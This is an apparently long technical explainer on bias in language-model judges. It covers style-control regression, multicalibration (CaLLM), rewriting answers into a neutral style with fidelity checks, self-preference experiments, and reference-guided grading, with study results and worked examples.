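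However, style control does not suit every task. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. LMArena therefore used the plain Bradley–Terry model for the search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

Adjusting for style is harder when a model replaces the voters. Arena's AutoEval uses a reward model to compare a new system's answers with existing ones, then combines these comparisons with human votes on other systems and ranks everything by the usual method. If the reward model picks answers with lists more often than people do, style coefficients fitted mostly to human votes will correct too little of its bias. A team that mixes human and model judgments should probably fit separate coefficients for each.

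### When style and quality go together

Suppose a judge has no length bias but prefers math answers that show their steps, because they are better, 69% of the time over answers that give only the result. This preference equals 0.8 in log-odds. Answers with steps are also longer, and the regression has a feature for length but none for showing steps, so it counts the 0.8 as an effect of length. After adjustment, a system that always shows its steps can score no higher than one that never does.

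More generally, let z be the difference in length and suppose that real quality rises with it by ρz on average. If the judge's actual length bias is γ, the regression estimates roughly

γ + ρ.

It then subtracts both. More verdicts make the estimate more precise but don't separate the two parts. If longer answers tend to be worse, ρ is negative and the regression underestimates the bias instead.

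Li and colleagues propose randomized trials to measure the effects of length and markdown directly. Extending the adjustment to sentiment has the same problem because, as Arena notes, positive sentiment may correlate with quality. An adjusted leaderboard is therefore most useful next to the raw one. If a system falls sharply after adjustment, it may have been winning on style, or its answers may be long because they contain more information, and someone has to read a sample of its wins to find out which.

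A single coefficient also assumes that style has the same effect on every task. In Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks*, the answers judges picked were shorter on average than the ones they rejected in 17 of 22 tasks and longer in the other five. These are a company's figures from its own benchmark, and judges may have picked the winning answers for their quality rather than their length.

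| Task | Picked (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter copy | 627 | 1,368 |
| Translation | 1,150 | 1,699 |
| Executive summaries | 3,287 | 2,698 |
| Short promotional posts | 1,695 | 1,225 |
| Promotional messages for X | 2,471 | 2,803 |

Even the two kinds of promotional text show opposite effects. A single coefficient for the whole benchmark would mostly reflect whichever tasks supplied the most comparisons. Fitting a separate coefficient for each task avoids this but requires many more verdicts.

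### Estimating the effect by experiment

Matched pairs avoid the confounding because the two answers don't differ in quality, so ρ drops out. If bullets add one point of log-odds in these pairs, as in the earlier example, one can subtract that point from the judge's confidence in other comparisons.

If a judge is 60% confident that a bulleted answer is better than a plain one, its log-odds are 0.41. Subtracting 1 gives −0.59, which lowers the confidence to 36% and reverses the verdict. At 90% confidence, the adjusted figure is 77% and the bulleted answer still wins.

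*Auditing the Judge* (2026) builds a procedure, HUB-J, on a similar idea. Instead of starting from a fixed list, it looks for possible biases in cases where judges and people disagreed. It then measures each one by making controlled changes to the input in cases where they agreed and recording how the judge's decision shifts. A regression removes the estimated effect without retraining the judge.

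The team, from Microsoft and Yonsei University, used 1,830 cases in which human and model verdicts clearly conflicted, from five public datasets. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives the average reversal rates for five features:

| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
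| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

For GPT-4o, recasting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 39.4% of verdicts. In a separate test on held-out cases, changing the length reversed 36.6%.

Lists and length clearly affect verdicts, but it is unclear how much of these rates is due to presentation bias. A writer who turns an answer into a comprehensive list may add items, and a focus on implementation is at least partly a difference in content. Some verdicts would also have changed if the judge had graded the same answers again. The rates should be treated as upper estimates unless people have checked that the rewrites kept the content the same.

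The regression corrected about 31.8% of the shifts that the biases had caused. If it worked equally well on every feature, GPT-4o's 39 reversals per 100 list rewrites would fall to about 27, a useful gain for a method that leaves the judge unchanged. The correction is probably incomplete partly because the regression subtracts a typical effect, while the actual effect varies from question to question. Subtracting one point can correct a math verdict but overturn a correct verdict about a short story, where bullets may not have raised the score.

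### Calibration within groups

Another approach uses human verdicts to correct the judge's confidence. A judge is calibrated if, when it is 80% confident that the first answer is better, people prefer that answer 80% of the time. It can be calibrated overall and still be biased, for instance if it is too confident in long answers and not confident enough in short ones.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as a failure of calibration within a group of comparisons. One group might contain the pairs in which the first answer is longer. Let Y be 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let f be the judge's confidence in it. The bias for group g is then

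the largest value, over all confidence bands, of |average of (Y − f) within g and that band|.

Measuring the bias separately in each confidence band prevents errors in different bands from cancelling. Suppose the judge's confidence in the longer answer is about 80% in 200 pairs where that answer comes first, but people chose it in only 120 of them. The bias in this band is 20 points, so the correction lowers 80% to 60% and does not change the verdict. If the judge's confidence is 55% and people chose the longer answer 40% of the time, the correction lowers 55% to 40% and reverses the verdict.

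Multicalibration requires this kind of accuracy in many overlapping groups at once, within a small tolerance. The method, CaLLM, works in four steps:

1. The judge compares each pair once and states its confidence.
2. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The program takes the difference between the two embeddings and compresses it.
3. A program called MCGrad receives this difference, the judge's confidence and human verdicts on a training set. It searches for groups in which the confidence is systematically wrong.
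4. MCGrad corrects the judge's confidence on new pairs.

The method doesn't require anyone to name the biases in advance, provided the embeddings capture the pattern of errors. The team tested it on five datasets, ranging from 709 to 73,900 comparisons, with Meta's open-weight Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The table gives the median reduction in calibration error compared with the uncorrected judge. The last column shows the best result among four existing methods, including the AlpacaEval length adjustment.

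| Bias | CaLLM | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 64% | 36% |
| Length | 60% | 22% |
| Favouring the judge's own model family | 46% | 31% |

Giving MCGrad the length group of each pair reduced the length error by about another third on average, so it helps to specify a bias that one already suspects. The correction also raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, and from 63% to 69% on the largest dataset. CaLLM has an advantage over existing methods because they mostly rely on answer order or length and do not learn from human verdicts. But it also had lower error than simpler calibration methods that did use such verdicts, in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

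These tests covered only biases involving position, length and model family, not formatting. A user could add a group for pairs in which the first answer has more markdown, and the theory predicts that this would help.

The main practical obstacle is that CaLLM needs human verdicts. It improved most on the large datasets. On the smallest, its accuracy only matched the best existing method, and the remaining position error was 13.4%, compared with 2.8% on the largest. CaLLM reduces bias less for groups that are rare in the training data, and may not reduce it at all for groups that are absent.

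CaLLM also measures bias against the human verdicts. If the annotators prefer long answers with mistakes, as the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study did, a perfectly calibrated judge will prefer them too. Style control on Chatbot Arena instead tries to remove the voters' own taste for length and markdown. CaLLM suits someone who wants to predict what users will choose. Grading correctness with it would require labels from experts who had checked the facts.

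Even then, the guarantee covers only averages within groups. Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a group, so a well-calibrated judge may still get the Denver question wrong. Arena's adjustment changes the systems' estimated strengths but not individual verdicts, so a vote for answer B stays in the data. This is fine for ranking systems over thousands of comparisons, but of little use to someone deciding whether to send one answer to a customer.

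## Rewriting answers into a common style before judging

In style normalization, a language model rewrites every answer in the same plain style, and the judge sees only the rewritten versions. This removes features that a markdown converter leaves behind, such as a chatty tone, stray labels or a long preamble. But the model can also change what an answer claims, and most of the effort goes into catching such changes.

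### The pipeline

1. Choose a rewriter that is neither the judge nor one of the contestants.
2. Fix the target style: a maximum length, a neutral register, one language, no formatting.
3. Pass every answer through the rewriter, including those already in that style.
4. Run a fidelity check on each rewritten answer, and redo or set aside any that fail.
5. Give the judge the rewritten answers, in both orders.
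6. Compare a sample of originals and rewrites by hand.

A model being graded is a poor choice of rewriter because it may leave its own answers almost unchanged while heavily rewriting the others. An experiment described below suggests that the judge is a poor choice too. A model closely related to either, such as a smaller one from the same company, probably carries some of the same risk.

The length limit should be a ceiling with no minimum. A rewriter that must produce 80 to 120 words has to invent something when the original has 30. Without a minimum, the answers will still differ somewhat in length, but invented content would be worse. A workable instruction is:

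> Rewrite the text below in plain prose of at most 120 words, with no headings, lists or bold type. Keep every claim, including any you think is false. Keep the writer's degree of certainty about each one. Add nothing. If a step or a reason is missing, leave it missing.

Leaving the question out of the rewriting prompt usually helps, because a model given "why does pasta cook more slowly in Denver?" may start answering it. Very terse answers are an exception, because the model can't faithfully rewrite "Yes, about 95" without the question.

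Answers already in plain prose go through the rewriter as well. Rewriting only half the answers would replace one difference in style with another, because every rewriter introduces its own patterns of wording. It would also expose only that half to the risk of damage from rewriting.

When contestants answer in different languages, the target language of the rewrite matters. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness or Fluency?* that when the question is in English, most judges tend to prefer English answers to those in other languages. How predictable a judge found the wording explained only part of this preference. Translating every answer into one language removes the language difference, but translation can also change a claim.

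Once no answer has any markdown, a markdown bias like the +0.76 in *Judging the Judges* can't affect the grades. As with stripping, if the prompt asks for a table, someone has to grade the table separately, using the original answer. Rewriting doesn't suit stories or code meant for people to read, because the style is part of the work.

### The Denver answers, claim by claim

A faithful rewrite of answer A might be:

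> The cause is probably the altitude. Air pressure is lower in Denver, so water boils there at roughly 95 °C instead of 100 °C. Pasta takes longer to cook in cooler water. It might need a few more minutes, although this probably depends on the pasta.

And of answer B:

> Water boils at exactly 100 °C everywhere on Earth. Denver's thin air carries heat away from the pot much faster. This rapid heat loss is certainly what slows the pasta.

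| Answer | Claim | Certainty before | Certainty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Altitude is the cause | "I think" | "probably" |
| A | Air pressure is lower in Denver | Stated flatly | Stated flatly |
| A | Water boils there near 95 °C, not at 100 °C | "roughly" | "roughly" |
| A | Pasta cooks more slowly in cooler water | Stated flatly | Stated flatly |
| A | It needs a few more minutes | "might" | "might" |
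| A | The extra time depends on the pasta | "probably" | "probably" |
| B | Water boils at exactly 100 °C everywhere (false) | Stated flatly | Stated flatly |
| B | Thin air carries heat away much faster (false) | Stated flatly | Stated flatly |
| B | Heat loss is what slows the pasta (false) | "no doubt about it" | "certainly" |

Certainty is hard to normalize because it is content as well as style. The rewrite replaces a phrase like "There is no doubt about it" with a single word that keeps the certainty. This is easier to do consistently with a small fixed vocabulary, such as "certainly", "probably" and "possibly", and no marker for flat statements.

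All three of B's false claims survive, as they should, since finding them is the judge's job.

### How a rewrite damages an answer

A model trained to be helpful tends to improve whatever it edits. It might rewrite B as "Pasta cooks slowly in Denver because the thin air lowers the boiling point of water." This version corrects the physics, so B would get credit for an explanation it got wrong. Rewriters can do damage in at least four ways, and each needs its own check.

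| Damage | Denver example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired error | B now has water boiling below 100 °C in Denver | Plant known errors in some answers and count how many survive |
| New error | A's 95 °C becomes 85 °C | Compare the numbers, names and negations in the two versions |
| Lost hedge | A's "probably depends on the pasta" becomes "depends on the pasta" | Compare the certainty of each claim |
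| Filled gap | A gains a sentence on why low pressure lowers the boiling point | Trace every claim in the rewrite back to the original |

A simple script can test whether rewriting corrects errors by changing one number in each of 50 correct answers, then counting how many of the wrong numbers remain after rewriting. Answers cut off halfway can similarly test whether rewriting adds missing content, since a faithful rewrite would leave them incomplete.

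The fidelity check itself has to run in both directions. If O is the set of claims in the original, each with its degree of certainty, and R is the set in the rewrite, then

lost = claims in O but not in R, and added = claims in R but not in O.

An answer passes when both sets are empty, meaning the rewrite neither dropped nor added a claim. A check that looks only for missing claims won't catch a rewrite that fills a gap in the original, because nothing has been removed. A corrected error shows up in both sets, because the rewrite drops a false claim and adds a true one. If a language model compares the texts, it should judge only whether they make the same claims. If it also has to consider whether the claims are true, it may accept a correction as no change. Splitting an answer into claims can also go wrong, so the check doesn't replace reading a sample by hand.

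In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took research ideas from 600 papers at two AI conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each idea in several styles. Two annotators then compared 40 rewrites in each style with their originals.

| Rewrite | Same scientific content | Same perceived quality |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Plain, with the rhetoric removed | 95.0% | 92.5% |
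| Verbose | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Overconfident | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Grand narrative | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Hype of several kinds at once | 87.5% | 82.5% |

The plain version, which is closest to the target style recommended here, changed the content in 2 of 40 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 1% to 17%. Styles that embellished more altered the idea more often, which supports choosing a plain target. These figures don't separate repairs from additions or lost hedges.

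Much of the checking can be automated for code, which, unlike prose, can be run on tests. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had a model restyle Python solutions and ran the old and new versions on the same tests. They discarded the 2% of solutions whose outputs differed.

An average damage rate can also hide damage that affects systems unequally. Suppose system X makes a serious error in 10% of its answers and system Y in 30%, and the rewriter repairs half of all errors. The judge then sees errors in 5% and 15% of answers, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. In general, repairing a share r of errors multiplies the gap by 1 − r, which always favors the weaker system. If the rewriter drops hedges, it hurts whichever system hedges most. The hand audit should therefore report results for each system separately. It should also cover enough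 answers, because when a reader finds no damage in n answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 answers and 1% for 300.

### Two synonyms, then a full paraphrase

A judge can recognize its own answers only by their style or their claims. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is therefore a useful test of what rewriting can remove. Mahbub and Feng tested this with five judges: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.

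The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 4,200 words and four options per question. For each of 2,086 questions, every model chose an option and gave a short reason. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's, once in each order, and Mahbub and Feng dropped any verdict that changed with the order. They kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right. They counted it as harmful self-preference when a judge picked its own wrong answer over the other model's right one.

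The three larger judges were more accurate overall but worse at spotting their own mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73% against the other models, but the true figure was 66%. In a separate test, the judges had to identify which of two answers they had written. They were much more likely to favour a wrong answer if they had recognized it as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

Llama-3.3-70B replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms to make the answer harder for the judge to recognize. The idea comes from methods for detecting machine-written text. A model gives unusually high probability to text it wrote, and even a small edit can lower that probability sharply. After the swap, the five judges recognized their own answers less often and picked the rival's correct answer more often. Four other judges gave similar results. The table shows how often each chose the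 right answer when its own was wrong, and how its accuracy changed over all pairs.

| Judge | Before the swap | After | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | about 0 |

The gains are small, and three of these four judges still picked their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The swap also makes a judge less likely to pick its own answer when that answer is right. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.1 for Llama-4-Maverick.

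Mahbub and Feng paid 30 annotators to compare 500 answers before and after the synonym swap, with five people on each. The annotators saw no difference in quality, so the result probably didn't come from clumsy synonyms making the judge's answer worse. The judges also reacted far more to a swap in their own answer than to swaps in pairs written by two other models. Restyling the judge's code in a programming task had a similar effect for Llama-3.3-70B. Its accuracy against GPT-4o's solutions rose from 39% to 50% in the harmful cases. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy improved against three of six other models and stayed the same against the rest.

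Mahbub and Feng then went further and had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would read like the judge's own. Self-preference rose instead of falling again, and the judges also became better at picking out their own answers.

### When style is equal, belief decides

A proposed explanation is that a judge can also recognize its own answer by what the answer claims. Once two answers read alike, the judge picks the one that matches how it would answer the question, which is usually the one it wrote.

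Suppose a judge wrote answer B, which includes the false claim that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. Changing "rapid" to "fast" in B makes it a little less familiar to the judge, which gives answer A a slightly better chance. Paraphrasing A in the judge's own style makes both answers familiar. But the judge still makes the same error about boiling points, so it still picks B.

Shared belief explains why some self-preference remains after paraphrasing, but it does not so easily explain why self-preference rises above its starting level. If agreement adds 1.5 in log-odds to the judge's own answer and familiar style adds 0.5, the judge picks its own answer σ(2.0) = 88% of the time. Removing the style difference should lower this to σ(1.5) = 82%. For the figure to rise instead, the paraphrase must have some other effect. It may remove features of the rival's style that had favoured the rival,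 such as a more persuasive way of arguing. It may also weaken the rival's argument, since the paraphrasing model judges that argument to be wrong. A two-way fidelity check on the paraphrases would help separate these explanations.

Another of their experiments put style and belief in conflict. The judge saw its own wrong option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges moved toward the correct option when the reason for it was in their own words, while the two weaker ones moved away from it. Style therefore still influences strong judges, and can sometimes outweigh their own answer.

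The paraphrasing experiment gives a reason not to use the judge as the rewriter, but it doesn't show that the pipeline above fails. In that pipeline, a third party rewrites both answers into a style that belongs to neither writer. Mahbub and Feng changed only one answer at a time and left changing both for later work.

### How much of it is self-preference at all

A judge may pick its own wrong answer because it wrote it, or because it can't tell that it is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control to tell these apart. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the opponent the same. Authorship can't affect the second comparison, because the judge wrote neither answer. True self-preference is the difference:

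Δ = probability of picking its own wrong answer − probability of picking another model's wrong answer.

They applied this to three of Mahbub and Feng's five judges on QuALITY:

| Judge | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |

The two small judges show no self-preference. Llama-4-Scout shows some, but only one fifth of what a simpler measurement would have recorded. Across four earlier studies and 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

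This weakens the measurements more than the explanation. A judge that relies on its own beliefs would favour a wrong answer it agreed with, no matter who wrote it, and the control found roughly that. The results were also much the same when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results for the two small judges don't contradict Mahbub and Feng, who found harmful self-preference mainly in the three larger ones. Roytburg and colleagues did not test the other two large models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick, as judges.

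The control shows a limit to how much disguising an answer's author can help. For Llama-4-Scout, authorship accounts for about 6.5 of the 35.3 points of self-preference and judgment error accounts for the rest, so even a perfect disguise should remove only about 6.5 points. The effect of authorship can be larger in other cases. On one set of everyday requests, Gemma-2-9B kept 22.9 points of self-preference after the correction.

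### When a third party rewrites both answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested something closer to the recommended pipeline. They took 500 requests from AlpacaEval and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competing models' answers, once in an "attractive" style and once in a humorous one. Each competing model then judged the pair. The researchers measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other models gave those answers. For this experiment, the panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash; it excluded DeepSeek-V3, which had rewritten the answers.

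The table gives the scores in percentage points for two pairs of chat models. Each pair compares a large model with a smaller one from the same family.

| Judge | Original answers | Attractive | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 2.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

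Self-preference mostly fell slightly, but it rose for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in the attractive style. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of the requests, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so most of these changes could be due to chance. The clearest improvement was for Llama-3.1-8B, a model without chat training, which dropped from 18.7 to 7.2 in the attractive style and to 7.4 in the humorous one. Chen and colleagues conclude that content probably drives some of the preference, because changing the style never removed it completely.

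The scores slightly understate the improvement. If δ is the quality gap between two answers in log-odds and b is the judge's bias, the score is

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) ≈ σ′(δ) × b

for a small b. The slope σ′ is steepest when the answers are equally good, so an unchanged bias gives a higher score as the gap narrows.

The gap narrowed considerably after the rewrites. The panel preferred the original answers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to those of the smaller Llama model 68.9% of the time, but this fell to 57.5% and 54.9% after the two rewrites. For the Qwen pair, it fell from 67.7% to 59.3% and 56.4%. For the Llama pair, the slope rises from 0.21 to about 0.24 after the attractive rewrite, so the same bias would score about 14% higher.

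The gap may have shrunk because the rewriting worked as intended, removing the part of the larger models' lead that came from the panel rewarding presentation. It may also have shrunk because DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model than the small contestants, corrected their errors and filled in what they had left out. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues plotted embeddings of one model's answers before and after rewriting, and offered the overlap as evidence that the content survived. That check is too coarse for grading, because "water boils at 95 °C in Denver" and "water boils at 100 °C in Denver" would probably sit close together on such a plot.

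Anyone who runs the pipeline can check whether the rewriter changes content by having experts compare a sample of answer pairs for correctness alone, before and after rewriting. If the experts also stop favoring the better answer after rewriting, the rewriter is changing content.

### Errors that style did not cause

Style is an obvious possible reason when a judge grades untidy work inaccurately. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 expert-scored exam answers by high-school students to 14 math problems. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two best judges they tried, missed the expert score by at least 2 points on 28.7% of the student answers, but on only 12.8% of solutions that language models wrote for the same problems. The marking scheme doesn't explain the errors on student work, since a second human grader rescored 50 of those answers and never differed from the first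 by as much as 2 points.

Students write less tidily than language models, so Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 answers that Gemini had misgraded by at least 2 points, keeping the logic but using a standard format. Gemini was still at least 2 points off on 64 of them (88.9%). It was less than 2 points off on the other eight, including two where it matched the expert score exactly. Even this small gain is uncertain, because the answers were selected for having been misgraded, and a few scores would probably have improved if Gemini had graded the originals again.

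Rewriting also left the students' reasoning unfamiliar, with mistakes no more like those a language model makes. Mao and colleagues measured how predictable each next step was to another model by taking the highest probability the model gave to any word fragment in the step. For steps containing errors, the average was 0.327 in model-written solutions and 0.110 in the students' own, and the students' figure fell to 0.060 after rewriting.

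A review of 64 large disagreements better explains what went wrong. In 26 cases, Gemini typically gave partial credit after a calculation error where the marking scheme gave none. In 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and in 18, the dispute was over skipped steps or unusual formatting. Only the last group has much to do with presentation, and a faithful rewriter can't add the steps an answer skipped.

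In one answer, a student assumed that a sequence was geometric after checking its first three terms, then left the first term out of a sum. Gemini mentioned both errors in its explanation but gave the answer 10 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 5. Rewriting the answer in a different style would not fix this, because Gemini had the marking scheme and found the errors but took off too few points for them.

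Rewriting works best when two answers are about equally good and the judge can tell what each one claims.

### Telling the judge what style each text has

Ji and colleagues tried to reduce style bias without rewriting the text. Their SciStyleExtractor module reads a research idea and gives the judge a label for its style, an estimate of how far it departs from neutral writing, and an instruction such as not to reward elaboration. The judge still reads the original, so there is no rewrite that could distort the content or need a fidelity check.

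They tested it on SciStyleBench, which has 15 versions of each of the 600 ideas. Some differ only in style, while others have richer content, hollow content or flawed logic. Three measures summarize a judge's behaviour:

- The style bias index is the average size of the difference between the score of a restyled idea and the score of a simple paraphrase. Lower is better.
- The substance recognition rate is how often the judge scores the version with better content higher.
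- The adversarial win rate is how often a good idea in plain words beats a poor one in attractive packaging.

On average over four general-purpose judges, with and without background literature, the module lowered the bias index only from 0.566 to 0.501. The other two measures rose much further, from 50.4% to 75.9% and from 55.4% to 89.9%. The average also hides opposite movements:

| Judge | Bias index | Substance recognition | Adversarial wins |
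|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 14% → 57% | 12% → 94% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 80% → 89% | 90% → 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 62% → 69% | 63% → 83% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 46% → 88% | 57% → 87% |

The two larger judges' scores became more sensitive to style, possibly because these judges had given many versions the same score, which keeps the bias index low but counts as a failure on the other two measures. When a judge starts to use more of the scale, all three numbers rise. At the extreme, OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a bias index of 0.08 in one setting and never scored the better content higher.

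The adversarial win rate has the same flaw as JudgeBiasBench. The worse idea always has the more attractive presentation, so a judge can score very well by marking down anything labelled as hype. This seems to have happened when a general-purpose language model supplied the labels instead of the trained module. Adversarial wins rose to 85.3%, but the bias index nearly doubled to 0.999, which Ji and colleagues interpret as over-correction. Marking down anything labelled as hype may also account for some of the trained module's 89.9%.

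## Giving the judge a reference answer

A reference answer gives the judge a standard to check an answer against, whereas stripping and rewriting change how the answer looks. Without a reference, the judge has to work out the correct answer itself or guess from signs such as a confident tone and a tidy layout. If the reference gives a boiling point of about 95 °C and answer B gives 100 °C, the judge only has to notice the difference.

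A reference answer makes errors easier to see but doesn't make the presentation less attractive. Suppose a judge sees no difference in quality between A and B, and B's bullets and confident tone are worth 1 point of log-odds. B then wins 73% of the time. If a reference shows that A is more accurate, and the judge counts this as 3 points, A wins σ(3 − 1) = 88% of the time. But in a matched pair, both versions agree with the reference equally well, so the judge would still choose the one with bullets and a confident tone 73% of the time, a signed bias score of +0.46.

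### Short answers, model answers and the judge's own answer

| Form | For the Denver question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | "Lower air pressure makes water boil near 95 °C in Denver." | Covers few claims |
| Full model answer | A paragraph on air pressure, the boiling point, cooler water and the extra cooking time | Has a length and style of its own |
| The judge's own answer | Whatever the judge writes before it sees A and B | Contains the judge's own mistakes |

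The short answer is enough for the judge to reject B's claim that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. It doesn't mention B's other claim, that thin air carries heat away from the pot much faster, so the judge has to assess that claim unaided. A full model answer covers more claims, which matters most for explanations and calculations with several steps.

Short references work best for questions whose answer is a single fact. A common prompt for these comes from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, and *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test judges. Under this prompt, only meaning matters, not grammar, punctuation or word order. An answer may hedge as long as it contains the whole reference and nothing that contradicts it, but a false statement is still false when hedged. A number must be correct to the reference's last significant figure, so with a reference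 of 120k, answers of 115k and 124k pass but 113k fails. These rules cover several kinds of presentation directly, so Answer A would not lose its mark for "I think".

### The first test, on ten math questions

Zheng and colleagues introduced reference-guided grading for language-model judges in 2023, after they noticed that GPT-4 misgraded answers to math problems it could solve. They had GPT-4 compare two small models' answers to 10 math questions, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 verdicts with the ordinary prompt, 6 when it reasoned step by step first, and 3 when it had a reference answer.

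The drop from 14 to 3 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance, so reasoning first may have provided much of the benefit. GPT-4 also wrote MT-Bench's reference answers. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the references for all 40 math and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

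A judge can benefit from its own answer, even though this gives it no new knowledge, because it writes that answer before seeing anyone else's. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 11 models answered questions with how well they graded other models' answers. On questions from a difficult multiple-choice set that Llama 3.1 405B had answered correctly, its grading score was 0.96 when the other model's answer was right but 0.60 when that answer was wrong. So it often accepted wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly itself. All 11 judges marked too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

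When the judges used their own answers as references, the correlation between how well they answered and how well they graded rose by an average of 0.35. This makes it easier to choose a judge, because skill at answering is a good guide to skill at grading, but it also means that a judge that answers badly will grade badly.

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Most of the evidence on ordinary requests, as opposed to math, comes from *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026). They tested 11 open models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on five datasets with 1,385 pairs of answers in total, where people had marked the better answer in each pair. The datasets cover everyday instructions, conversations, summaries written to a specification, and tasks such as extraction and rewriting. One of them is the adversarial part of LLMBar,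 which has 319 pairs in which the more attractive answer doesn't follow the instruction.

GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the 11 judges, wrote the references. The judges compared each pair in both orders, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that matched the human choice.

| Prompt | Reference | All five datasets | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| Plain, with reasoning first | None | 71.2% | 60.1% |
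| Plain | The judge's own | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Plain | GPT-4o's | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| New | None | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| New, judging similarity (RefMatch) | GPT-4o's | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| New, judging quality (RefEval) | GPT-4o's | 79.1% | 74.9% |

Adding a reference to the plain prompt raised average accuracy by only 1.7 points. The best prompt, RefEval, tells the judge to check each answer's facts against the reference, study how the reference fulfils the instruction, and compare how closely each answer matches the reference. Its accuracy was 6.8 points higher than the plain prompt's.

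The reference doesn't deserve credit for all of that. RefEval also contains rules that have nothing to do with a reference, such as checking numbers and preferring a brief answer unless the user asked for an explanation. Shi and colleagues tested a version with these rules and no reference, which is the fifth row of the table. It separates the two effects:

| | All five datasets | Adversarial pairs |
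|---|---|---|
| Gain from the new rules alone | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Further gain from the reference and instructions for using it | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Total | 6.8 points | 13.2 points |

Nearly half the improvement on the adversarial pairs therefore came from the rewritten prompt. Anyone who adds a reference and a new prompt together should also test the new prompt without the reference.

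Even the 7.1 points don't directly measure a fall in presentation bias. The attractive answer is always the worse one, as in JudgeBiasBench, so a judge can raise its score just by penalizing polished answers. As the log-odds example showed, a reference can also make a judge more accurate without changing its preference for bullets. Testing for such a change would require judging matched pairs with and without a reference, which Shi and colleagues did not do.

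The rule about brief answers may have over-corrected. Without a reference, the new prompt lowered accuracy on MT-Bench conversations from 74.6% to 70.9%, perhaps because the users there often wanted detail. Adding a reference raised it to 76.7%, only 2.1 points above the plain prompt.

### Which judges gain

Small judges gain most from a stronger model's references. These are the averages over the five datasets for six of the 11 judges:

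| Judge | New prompt, no reference | RefEval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |

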